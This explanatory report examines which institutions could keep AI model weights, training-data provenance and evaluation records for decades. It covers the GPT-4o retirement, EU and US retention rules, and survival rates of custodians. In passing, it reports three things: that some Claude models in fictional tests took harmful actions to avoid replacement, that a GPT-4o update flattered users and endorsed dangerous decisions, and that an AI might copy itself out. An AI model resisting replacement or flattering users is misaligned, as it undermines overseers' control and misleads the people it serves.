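# Choosing institutions to keep AI model weights, training-data provenance and evaluation records for decades

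## What has to be kept and what a custodian does

Long-term custody of an AI model means that an institution is responsible for keeping the model's files and the records about it, for decades if necessary. Developers often retire a model within two or three years, but reasons to use it again, such as a lawsuit or a scientific comparison, can arise much later, when the developer has lost interest or no longer exists.

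Three assets have to be kept. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and the right software can use them to run the model. Its training-data provenance is the record of which data it learned from, where they came from and on what legal terms. Its evaluation record contains the tests people ran on it, with the prompts, settings, outputs and scores, and the judgments they drew from the results. A custodian is an institution that holds any of these assets and is responsible for keeping them safe, whether or not it owns them. Archivists have little practice in preserving AI, and Kilbride wrote in *After the repository*, on the Digital Preservation Coalition's website, that the field had "barely even begun to think about" doing so at a systemic level.

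### A retired model

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, shows how a model goes out of use. In late January, OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, since only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Software developers could still reach it through the company's programming interface, where dated versions called snapshots stay available for longer. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its running list of retirements, set the shutdown of the earliest GPT-4o snapshot for 23 October 2026. The same list schedules the first GPT-5 snapshot, from August 2025, to shut down on 11 December 2026, only about 16 months later. In its January announcement, OpenAI covered only access to GPT-4o, not what would happen to the weights.

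*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位, follows users who have pressed that point about GPT-4o. A petition to keep the model available had 23,930 signatures by 11 October, while a February petition for its weights had 472. In July a coalition under an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version or, failing that, to promise publicly not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded by October. That month one campaigner drafted a narrower request for the trained model without its training data or internal tools. Such a deposit would preserve the weights but not the training-data provenance or evaluation records, and the weights could not run on their own.

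### The weights and what they need to run

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, so this estimate assumes a large model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Ten snapshots in three copies each would take up 60 terabytes, still a modest amount for an archive. Running the model requires much more hardware. The weights alone would fill 25 accelerator chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, leaving no room for the computation.

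The reason for keeping ten snapshots is that a name such as GPT-4o covers several different sets of weights. In April 2025 OpenAI issued an update that made the model flatter its users and go along with plainly dangerous decisions, then withdrew it within days, according to 量子位. An investigator might want that exact version. A single snapshot can also exist in several forms. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that engineers often lower a model's numerical precision before serving it, which can measurably change its accuracy while the name stays the same. A depositor should therefore hand over the form that users were served and state its precision.

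A weights file cannot do anything alone. Ordinary software reaches a machine as instructions for its hardware. A model file, as *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) explains, describes a series of operations and the learned numbers, and a separate program, the inference engine, has to carry them out. For a language model the custodian needs at least:

- the tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model takes as input (with a different vocabulary the input turns to nonsense);
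- the configuration, which gives the arrangement of the model's layers and its fixed settings;
- the inference code, with the libraries and drivers under it;
- hardware on which that code runs, or software that imitates such hardware.

The inference code is the item most likely to decay, because it depends on so much other software. Cesarano and Monperrus traced the dependencies of 48 open-source projects that together could make up a working AI system, and found 11,508 packages containing about 392 million lines of code. Running one model requires only part of that code, since the count includes tools for collecting data and for training.

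*Enabling stable preservation of ML algorithms in high-energy physics with petrifyML* (2025) describes a partial remedy from particle physics, a tool that converts trained models into plain Python or C++ code, or into ONNX, a widely used exchange format, so that they need less other software to run. Those models are far smaller than the ones behind chatbots. Conversion can also change a model's numerical results, so a custodian should also keep the original.

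The model was also only part of the product people used. In September 2025, according to 量子位, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model answered when they raised emotional or sensitive subjects, and the head of ChatGPT explained this as a safety measure. Output filters also change what users see. Anyone who later wants to know what a given user saw will need that day's routing rules and filter settings as well as the weights.

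### Why nobody can rebuild provenance afterwards

If a software company loses the log of how it built a program, it can in principle run the build again and get a new log. A lost training log can't be replaced this way, as Cesarano and Monperrus explain, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights. This is partly because a computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. If it keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The processors in a training cluster finish their shares of the work in an order that varies from run to run, and the resulting small differences compound over millions of steps.

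Someone who suspects that a developer left something off its list of training data cannot settle the matter by retraining the model and comparing the two. The record the developer made at the time is the only authoritative account. A hash, the digital fingerprint of a file, can show that the weights have not changed since deposit, but not how they were produced.

The data also change, because web pages change and suppliers alter how they clean the data they sell. Datasets can disappear, too. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, by Ananny, Corry and colleagues, found no standard procedure for withdrawing a dataset, and several cases in which a withdrawn dataset kept circulating.

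In late 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion samples used to train image generators. Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody could list all the generators derived from the dataset. If each model had had a provenance record, searching an index would have produced that list.

### Why a score needs its prompts and settings

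On one widely cited test, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. A model that answered "not prime" every time would score 50% if half the numbers on the test were prime, and zero if all of them were. A reader who has only the two percentages therefore cannot tell whether GPT-4 lost an ability or began giving the same answer regardless of the number. The test questions and the model's answers would show which had happened.

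Settings matter as much, including the degree of randomness in the model's answers, the instructions that precede each question, and whether the tester examined the bare model or the product with its filters. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a report on speech recognition, gives a usable list of what to keep. For each version it puts into service, the project plans to store the model archive, a checksum for every file, the full evaluation report with the evaluator's configuration, identifiers for the training run and the datasets, and the prompt, context, decoder and normalisation settings. Normalisation can decide whether a transcript with "10" counts as wrong when the reference has "ten", and so can raise or lower the error rate of an unchanged model.

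These records are easy to lose because they are often stored on someone else's service. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that its Evals platform, where customers built and stored tests, would become read-only on 31 October and shut down on 30 November. It also planned to shut down its stored prompts on 30 November. Customers who kept their tests and prompts only there had about six months to move them.

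### Who may want them decades later

Such records already matter in court cases. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports on relatives who blame ChatGPT for deaths and have brought their claims to San Francisco. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) puts the number of coordinated suits at 33. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) covers a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old student, who allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o to about one week. A dated evaluation record would do much to confirm or refute that. The parents also blame the product's memory of earlier conversations and the limited amount of text the model could take into account, neither of which an expert could reconstruct from the weights alone.

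Such suits may end within a few years, so the case for keeping material longer rests mainly on questions that nobody has asked yet. *AI Model History is Being Lost*, an essay on vale.rocks, argues that researchers will discover traits in later models and want to look for them in earlier ones, which they cannot do if the earlier models no longer run. Repeating an old safety test requires both the weights and the original prompts and settings. The retirement of a model has already harmed research. Blankvoort's *The benefits of open-source AI* recounts that nearly a hundred papers had used Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, when the company announced in March 2023 that it would discontinue it.

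The vale.rocks essay reasonably doubts that enough people would pay a third party to host old models, but hosting means keeping a model ready to answer at any moment. Storing two terabytes that someone loads once in ten years is a far smaller undertaking.

### The three assets call for different treatment

A custodian has the most reason to lock up the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), on defending models against theft, treats protecting them as a business and national security requirement. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, goes further, arguing that some weights may be too dangerous to keep at all because a thief might take them or the AI might copy itself out. He is criticizing Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its released models for at least the company's lifetime. His argument is strong for a model already shown to be dangerous, and it means that a custody agreement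 needs a rule on who may order destruction, and on what evidence. It is much weaker for GPT-4o, whose supporters cite OpenAI's own low risk ratings for cybersecurity, biology and autonomy. Where weights are already public, secrecy is pointless and many copies are the best protection against loss. *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial* (Alvy, 2026) describes volunteers who keep open-weight models available on a file-sharing network.

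Provenance poses a different problem, because the material behind it includes people's private conversations and other people's copyrighted work. In June 2026 the mother of a young woman who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. In her complaint, Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), she asks for the deletion of models and training data built from the conversations of vulnerable users, and for auditable provenance controls in the future. A court could grant both only if the record can outlast the data. Candela, Dobreva and colleagues (2025), in *A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage*, ask whether heritage archives should likewise preserve documentation about training data in place of the data. They must do so with illegal material. For other material, keeping only the documentation has a drawback, since nobody can search a description for something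 its writer left out.

Privacy can also conflict with a court's needs. Law360's *OpenAI* covers a May 2025 order requiring the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected to the order as an unprecedented violation of privacy.

Evaluation records are most useful when outsiders can read them, because their purpose is to let someone other than the developer judge what the developer knew and whether its tests were any good. A few parts do need to be restricted, such as outputs that contain instructions for a weapon, or test questions that would stop being useful if they leaked into the training data of later models. The model weights, training-data provenance and evaluation records do not all have to be kept by one institution under one access rule.

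### Four kinds of custodian and three questions

The developer is the custodian by default. It has the files and the expertise, but upkeep costs money and an old model may be evidence against the developer, so it also has reasons to get rid of the files. The alternatives fall into four kinds.

- A state custodian is a government body, such as a national archive or laboratory, or an organisation that several governments create by treaty. Public law sets its duties and public money pays for it.
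- A trust is an arrangement in which trustees hold assets for named beneficiaries or a stated purpose. Trustees are fiduciaries: the law binds them to use their powers for that benefit or purpose and not for their own gain.
- A cooperative belongs to the members who use it, for example developers, universities and insurers, and those members govern it.
- An independent archive is an organisation whose main work is preservation, such as a non-profit repository, and which accepts material under a deposit agreement.

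The kinds can overlap, and an archive may well take the legal form of a trust. To judge what any institution offers, a depositor needs two concepts, accountability and credible commitment. Accountability exists when a named party must answer for the asset, someone else can see enough to demand an answer, and a bad answer brings a sanction. A credible commitment is a promise that the institution can't break, or can't break without serious loss, and whose breach would be noticed. Suppose OpenAI gave the GPT-4o campaigners the promise they asked for and did no more. There would be a named party, but no outsider could see whether the files still existed. If they vanished, the company would lose some reputation at most, and only if people found out. Even if the promise were sincere, it would provide neither accountability nor a credible commitment.

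Three questions apply to any proposed custodian: whether it will survive for as long as someone may need the asset, whether it will keep to the purpose for which it received the asset, and who can hold it to account. An institution can survive but stop serving that purpose, which is called purpose drift. Meeting one of these tests doesn't guarantee meeting the others. For example, a government may last a century but put the weights to military use, and a cooperative may honour every term of its agreement only until its members stop paying.

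## What developers promise and what the law requires

The European Union, California and New York require developers to keep documents about their most advanced AI models for five or ten years. None of these rules covers the weights, so whether a retired model's weights still exist in twenty years depends mostly on what its developer has promised. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made the most explicit promise.

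### Anthropic's promise to keep weights

In November 2025 Anthropic undertook to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on. The term is "at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives four reasons:

- Safety: in fictional test scenarios, some Claude models that faced replacement and had no other recourse took harmful actions to avoid it.
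- Users: some people value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable.
- Research: scientists can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- Model welfare: models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally and that retirement affects. Anthropic calls this the most speculative reason.

The company still retires models because the cost of keeping them available to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number. When it retires one, it will also produce a post-deployment report. Staff interview the model about its development and use, record its answers and any preferences about future models, and store the transcripts with their own analysis. Anthropic does not promise to act on those preferences. In a pilot with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model's answers were mostly neutral about its retirement but included requests for a standard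 interview process and more help for users attached to a retiring model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page.

A post-deployment report is a useful addition to an evaluation record but cannot replace one, because it contains a model's answers about itself at the end of its service. Anthropic's commitment does not mention the prompts, settings and outputs of earlier tests, training-data provenance, or the tokenizer and inference code needed to run the weights. Anthropic would presumably keep the tokenizer and code too, but a depositor drafting a similar promise should list them.

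The wording leaves other gaps. Anthropic decides what counts as significant internal use, so the promise might not cover a model that it trained, tested and then shelved, although an investigator might want that model most. The announcement doesn't specify the number of copies, no outsider has a right to inspect them, and there is no successor to take them over. The guaranteed term also ends when the company ceases to exist, which is when an outside custodian becomes necessary. If another firm bought Anthropic, or bought only its models in a bankruptcy sale, the two sides could disagree about whether the promise still applied.

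Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, was the first model to go through the full retirement process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service, and to software developers on request. The model's interview answers included an interest in continuing to write, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter for weekly essays, to run for at least three months. Staff review each essay before posting it but do not edit it. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for later models. It also warns that an interview's context and the model's confidence that the interview is legitimate can bias the answers.

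Continued access helps with custody in a way that Anthropic does not list: it gives outsiders at least some evidence that a model's weights still exist. Anyone who pays for the service can check that Opus 3 still responds. For a model that Anthropic only stores, outsiders have to rely on the company's statements.

### Whether preservation benefits the model

*Model weight preservation*, an essay on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, responds to the welfare reason. It argues that Anthropic's commitment probably does little direct good but sets a valuable precedent, because an AI company has acted partly out of concern for its models, avoided an irreversible step, and begun to build a cooperative relationship with future AI systems.

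It is unclear what storing a model preserves. If a model has interests at all, they might belong to the model as an abstract pattern, to a copy running on particular chips, or to the series of copies that handles one conversation. A file on a disk preserves the pattern, but it does not keep any running copy or conversation going. The essay compares this to a laboratory keeping a person's DNA and later growing happy people from it. The person would not expect to survive as one of them.

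The essay considers the objection that a model's weights, unlike a person's DNA, encode its psychology. It replies that a perfect psychological and genetic double in a distant galaxy would not keep anyone alive either. It allows that a chain of copying might carry over some of what matters in survival, and suggests keeping the original hardware copy in case it does. Keeping all the hardware is unrealistic. Three chatbots that the essay's author asked for estimates said that storing one copy of a Claude model would cost under $100 a year, and that preserving all the hardware running it would cost a million to a hundred million times as much.

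The same doubt weakens part of the safety case, because a stored file will reassure an AI system only if the system treats storage as a form of survival. A capable system might reach the essay's conclusion instead.

Old weights are useful to researchers and courts whether or not the model gains anything from being kept, so this dispute matters less to someone choosing a custodian than the essay's point about credibility. According to the essay, people are unlikely to believe an absolute commitment to preserve weights, because some might prove too dangerous to keep, and would probably find a commitment with stated safety exceptions more believable. Anthropic's announcement has no such exceptions.

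### Other developers

As of October 2026, OpenAI had not answered the campaigners' request for a promise about GPT-4o's weights. The Meditations on Digital Minds essay counts Anthropic's commitment among the few such steps by any AI company. A depositor who deals with Google, Meta or another developer should ask for a written commitment that states which models and files the company will keep and for how long. Without one, it is safest to assume that the company may delete the weights at any time.

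Developers promise to keep records more often than they promise to keep weights, because they can commit to keeping records by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Checking whether a developer has signed the code, and which chapters, is a quick way to learn what it has promised to keep.

### Whom the rules bind

The EU's AI Act treats two groups separately. One is providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, education, credit assessment or law enforcement. *Article 18* requires them to keep documentation for ten years, but this duty has not started. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The date for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built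 into regulated products, such as medical devices, it is now 2 August 2028.

The other group is the providers of general-purpose models, including the models behind chatbots. Their duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the code of practice offers them a voluntary way to show that they comply. A provider that does not sign the code must show this in another way. The European Commission says the code's transparency chapter is open to all of these providers, while its safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk". The Commission can demand information, gain access to models or order recalls from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

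California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both apply to "frontier developers". A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties.

### Weights

Article 18 requires a provider to keep the technical documentation, the documentation of its quality management system, any changes and decisions by the outside bodies that certify products, and the EU declaration of conformity. It does not require the provider to keep the AI system itself.

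The two state laws mention weights only as something to protect from theft. Large developers must describe how they secure unreleased weights, and developers must report any weight theft or tampering that leads to death or injury. A developer that deleted every copy of an old model would break neither rule.

The EU code may encourage deletion. Signatories with systemic-risk models must maintain security measures for a model, in the European Commission's wording, "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". Strong security costs money every year, so a company has a financial reason to delete a retired model that earns nothing. The code exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download, so the burden on an old model should disappear as public models improve. The reason to delete is therefore strongest in the first years after retirement,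 and a depositor should agree terms with the developer before the model is retired. The code does not list handing a copy to a custodian as a way to end the duty, so the agreement should also settle who is responsible for securing that copy.

Courts can fill some of this gap by ordering a company to preserve particular files for a lawsuit, as happened with OpenAI's output logs in May 2025. Both state laws leave duties under other laws intact. A preservation order covers only what the case needs, and normally only while the case lasts.

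### Training-data provenance

The duty to keep provenance records comes mainly from the code's transparency chapter. The full text is in AGORA, a public collection of AI laws and policies, as *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). Signatories must document each model, update the documentation when something changes, and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model went on the market. A standard form has fields for the source, type, scope and volume of the training data and for how the developer selected and cleaned them. Signatories must also protect the documentation from unintended alteration, which is a modest version of fixity (a file being unchanged since its deposit).

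The form describes the training data without fully recording it. It might show that a developer collected web pages and licensed some books, but not whether a particular book was among them. Documentation under the code would help to trace the models trained on a dataset such as LAION-5B only if developers had named their sources precisely enough to identify it. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

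The ten-year period starts at release, however long the model stays in use. For a model released in August 2025 and retired in December 2026, like the first GPT-5 snapshot, the period ends in August 2035, less than nine years after retirement. If a model stayed in service for twelve years, a signatory could discard the earliest version of its documentation while the model was still in use.

Outsiders have limited access to this material. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, can request it, and companies that build products on a model can obtain the parts intended for them. The code encourages developers to publish the material but does not require them to. In California and New York, the report a developer must publish with a new model covers its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, among other things, but not its training data.

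### Evaluation records

The EU code goes furthest here. A provider that signs the safety and security chapter must keep a detailed account of its model evaluations, including strategies and results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. It must also keep records of serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the incident or the record, whichever is later.

The provider must also give the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release, though this can be delayed by 15 business days. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the report must contain all the evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and describe the tests, the scoring and the methods used to draw out the model's abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation.

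Five samples would help a later reader spot a gross failure, such as a model that gives the same answer to every question, but they are too few to reliably show rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a hundred times, five random samples have about a 5% chance of including one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it has to ask while the developer still has them.

The provider must give the AI Office "access" to the report, but may do this by sending a link to a web page, so the report does not amount to a deposit. If the Office relied on a link to the developer's own site and never saved a copy, the report could be lost if the company closed.

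California requires much less. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a report that summarises their risk assessments and the results. They may redact trade secrets and other sensitive passages. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a developer that does so to describe and justify the redactions where it can, and to "retain the unredacted information for five years". The act does not state when the five years begin, though the natural reading is the date of publication.

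This rule requires developers to keep only the text they redact from published documents. It does not cover prompts, outputs and settings that were never in the document, and a developer that publishes a short summary with no redactions has nothing to retain. Enforcement is also weak. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the act's penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The penalties cover missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework, but not a failure to retain. They also apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers have the same retention duty. However, employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents may report a breach of the act to the Attorney General, such as the disappearance of unredacted files, and their employer may not retaliate.

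### What New York removed

New York nearly adopted a far stronger rule. An earlier print of the RAISE bill, S. 6953-A, published by the New York State Senate, would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. Developers would also have had to keep the unredacted safety protocol and the report of a yearly independent audit for the same period.

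Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after the legislature had revised the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still lists a duty to keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years. But Hochul had also negotiated changes with lawmakers, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

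That amendment repealed and replaced the whole article. The new text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the audit and the duty to keep replicable test records. The remaining retention rule is California's, which requires developers to keep for five years any information they redact from a published document. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

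Under the earlier print, a developer that releases a model in January 2027 and retires it in January 2030 would have had to keep full test records until January 2035. The current law requires the developer to keep the redacted passages of its launch report until about January 2032 and sets no period for the test records.

The new text sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the earlier print. As in California, failure to retain is not among the violations that carry these penalties. Only the Attorney General can seek them, and the act gives private citizens no right to sue.

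Many summaries still describe the old version of the law. One in the National Law Review describes a requirement that developers keep unredacted protocols for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. Readers can usually recognise an outdated summary by its references to "critical harm" and to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The current law uses the term "catastrophic risk" and assigns oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

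### If the developer closes

Article 18 requires each EU member state to determine how the documentation will stay available to its authorities for the rest of the ten years if a provider, or its authorised representative in that country, goes bankrupt or ceases its activity. Each state decides who will store the files and who will pay. The article covers only the documentation of high-risk systems, so it would not preserve the records of a general-purpose model, let alone its weights.

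The state laws handle the problem less well. Both define a frontier developer as the person who trained the model or began to train it, so a buyer that acquired only the files would not seem to inherit the retention duty. An earlier version of the New York bill would have passed the developer's responsibilities to anyone who bought all the rights in a model. The current act does require a large developer to renew a disclosure statement when a model's ownership changes, which at least creates a record of the sale.

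### Making a promise enforceable

Both state laws require large developers to comply with the risk frameworks they publish and penalize those that don't, so a developer could make a promise more credible by writing it into its framework. If Anthropic did this with its commitment on weights, the Attorney General of either state could sue over a deletion. Anthropic would have to argue that preserving weights helps to manage catastrophic risk, and its concern about models that resist replacement gives it some basis for that.

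The developer could still change its mind, but it would have to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Outsiders would then know that the promise had been dropped, though perhaps only after the files were gone. The penalty is also small, since $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. This would still be better than a statement on a website, and it would cost the developer almost nothing to offer.

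The table sets out who must keep each asset under the promises and rules described above.

| Asset | Who must keep it | What they must keep | For how long | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anthropic, by its own promise | Weights of released models and of those in significant internal use | At least the company's lifetime | The promise gives no outsider this right |
| Weights | Other developers | Nothing under these EU and state retention rules | No period | Nobody, unless a court orders preservation for a case |
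| Training-data provenance | Signatories of the EU code's transparency chapter | Model documentation, with a description of the data | Ten years from market release | The European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Evaluation record | Signatories of the EU code's safety and security chapter | A detailed account of evaluations and results | At least ten years from market release | The European Commission, through the AI Office |
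| Evaluation record (incidents) | Signatories of the EU code's safety and security chapter | Records of serious incidents | At least five years from the incident or the record, whichever is later | The European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Evaluation record (redacted parts) | Frontier developers under SB 53 and, from January 2027, the RAISE Act | Information removed from published documents | Five years | The state Attorney General, but with no listed penalty for failure to retain |
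| Documentation of high-risk systems | Providers under Article 18, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Technical, quality-management and certification documents | Ten years from market release or first use | National authorities in the EU |
| Post-deployment reports | Anthropic, by its own promise | Interview transcripts and the company's analysis | No separate term stated | The promise gives no outsider this right |

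## Estimating how long a custodian will survive

Anthropic promises to keep its models' weights for at least as long as the company exists, and any outside custodian can likewise keep its promise only while it exists. Nobody can predict when a particular company or archive will end, but researchers have counted how many organisations of various kinds ended over a given period. A depositor can use these counts to make a rough first estimate, after checking what each researcher counted as an end.

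### Hazard rate and half-life

An organisation's hazard rate is the chance that it closes during a year, given that it was open at the start of that year. Suppose 100 archives each have a hazard rate of 10%. About ten close in the first year, and about nine of the remaining 90 close in the second. The group's half-life is the time it takes for half of the archives to close, which here is about six and a half years.

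If the hazard rate h is constant, the share of the group that survives t years is (1 − h)<sup>t</sup>. For a half-life of H years, that share is 2<sup>−t/H</sup>, so a quarter of the group is left after two half-lives and an eighth after three. A constant rate also means that age does not affect the risk, so an 80-year-old organisation is as likely to end next year as an eight-year-old one. Humans do not follow this pattern, and researchers have to check whether organisations do.

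### Companies

The largest of these studies, *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015), analysed 26,561 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. A company's life began when it first reported sales in Compustat, a financial database, and ended when it stopped reporting them.

The half-life estimate depends on whether it includes companies that were still alive in 2009. Using only companies that both appeared and disappeared during the period gave about seven years, which is too low because it leaves out the companies that lasted longest. Methods that include the survivors gave between 10.5 and 12 years. The 12-year figure comes from a hazard rate of 5.8% a year, calculated by dividing the number of deaths by the total number of years all the companies lived.

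The risk hardly changed with age and was similar across business sectors. Companies were a little safer in their first few years after listing, perhaps because they still had the money they had raised. Companies that were larger when they entered the data tended to last longer.

Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of the company deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused only 8%. Another 15% of the companies left the stock market, and for 28% the database lists the reason as "other".

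### Government agencies and intergovernmental organisations

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, studied 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the end of 1997. He gives this as 62%, although 251 out of 426 is 59%. He counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. He left out educational and research institutions, so his figures do not cover most national laboratories.

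Lewis's data contain 6,550 agency-years, each representing one agency observed for one year. Dividing the 251 endings by that number gives an average hazard rate of about 3.8% a year. If the rate is constant, which Lewis could not establish, the half-life is roughly 18 years.

Politics was one of the main reasons agencies ended. An agency's hazard rate was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president who was in office when the agency was created. It more than tripled when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress at the agency's creation and the other party later controlled both. War also raised the risk. Agencies created by legislation were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, because abolishing them takes another act of Congress.

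States founded 561 intergovernmental organisations between 1815 and 2005, counting only bodies with at least three member states and a permanent secretariat. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ended. Successors with a substantially different membership or mandate replaced 61 of the 218. Member states dissolved 58, another 48 lapsed into inactivity, and 40 merged with other organisations or became part of them. About half of the 218 ended within twenty years of their founding.

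Unlike listed companies, intergovernmental organisations became less likely to close as they aged, so a depositor can take some reassurance from an older one. The risk of closure was highest in the first three decades and levelled off at about fifty years. Organisations with a technical or scientific purpose lasted longer than those concerned with security, and global ones lasted longer than regional ones.

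### Research data repositories

Of these groups, research data repositories are the closest to what a depositor needs, because their purpose is to keep files. In *Disappearing repositories*, Strecker, Pampel and colleagues (2023) found that 191 (6.2%) of the 3,069 repositories listed in re3data, an international registry, in January 2023 had closed. They counted a repository as closed if its data were no longer accessible at the old address or a new one, or if its website said the service had ended. The registry started only in 2012, so it probably missed many earlier closures.

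Among the 158 closed repositories with known dates, the median age at closure was 12 years. This figure is not a half-life because it leaves out the repositories that are still running, which make up about 94% of the total. The seven-year estimate for companies also leaves out survivors.

The study also tracked what happened to the data, unlike the studies of companies and agencies. Of the 191 closed repositories, 84 (44%) named another repository that had taken over their data. Another 90 (47%) neither named a successor nor kept any access open, so their data may be lost. In three cases the receiving repository later closed too, and in one of those Strecker and colleagues found no further successor.

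Reasons were found for only 71 of the closures. In 37 cases, the operating organisation had restructured or considered the repository's mission complete, and in 27 the repository had lost its funding. Only five closed because of technical difficulties and two because of hacking or other security incidents. On this evidence, a depositor should examine a custodian's budget and parent organisation more closely than its equipment.

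A newer count gives a much higher figure. Macgregor and Davidson (2026), in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, tested the web addresses of 3,751 European repositories in June 2025 and found that 824 (22%) were dead. Their list included entries from a 2006 registry, which helped them find repositories that current registries may have dropped. They also counted a repository as dead if it had reopened elsewhere without redirecting its old address. Its files might still exist, but a reader with an old link would not find them.

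Macgregor and Davidson convert their result into a decline of 1.07% a year, which would mean a half-life of about 64 years. That estimate is too optimistic because the calculation treats all 3,751 repositories as if they had been open since the start of a 23-year period. Many opened later and had less time to fail. If the average repository had been open for 12 years, the same number of failures would imply a rate of about 2% a year and a half-life of about 34 years.

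### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The share of institutions that has ended depends on how long the researchers watched, so the figures for repositories (6.2%), intergovernmental organisations (39%) and federal agencies (59%) do not by themselves show which type is safer. Any group with a half-life of ten years would lose 6.2% of its members in 11 months, 39% in seven years and 59% in 13 years.

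Hazard rates are easier to compare because they account for the years each organisation was at risk. Calculated the same way, the rate is 5.8% a year for listed companies and about 3.8% for federal agencies. The rates still depend on what counts as the end of an organisation. If only bankruptcy and liquidation counted for companies, their rate would fall to about 0.5% a year and their half-life would rise from 12 years to about 150.

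Neither definition suits a depositor as it stands. When one company buys another, the files normally pass to the buyer, so the merger is not in itself a loss, but the buyer may have no interest in keeping old models. Government bodies raise the same difficulty. Lewis treats the National Archives and Records Service, set up in 1949, as a new agency, although it kept much of the character of its predecessor, the National Archives Establishment. For anyone with records there, the change was a reorganisation rather than a loss.

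The counts can also miss real losses. A company that survives for a century but deletes a retired model after five years would count as a success. A depositor needs to know the yearly chance that custody fails for any reason, and none of these studies measures it. Strecker and colleagues come closest, showing that about half of the closed organisations in their study left no sign of where their data had gone, even though they had been set up to keep it.

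### What very old institutions can show

Another approach is to study institutions that have lasted for centuries and copy what they do. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, began studying them formally in 2019. Its Organizational Continuity Project aims to find lessons that others can use from the longest-lived organisations (Long Now, 2021).

In *The Data of Long-Lived Institutions*, Alexander Rose, who led the foundation for many years, cites a survey that found 5,500 companies more than 200 years old. Of these, 3,100 were in Japan and 90% had 300 employees or fewer. Among 1,000 companies more than 300 years old, 23% were in the alcohol industry.

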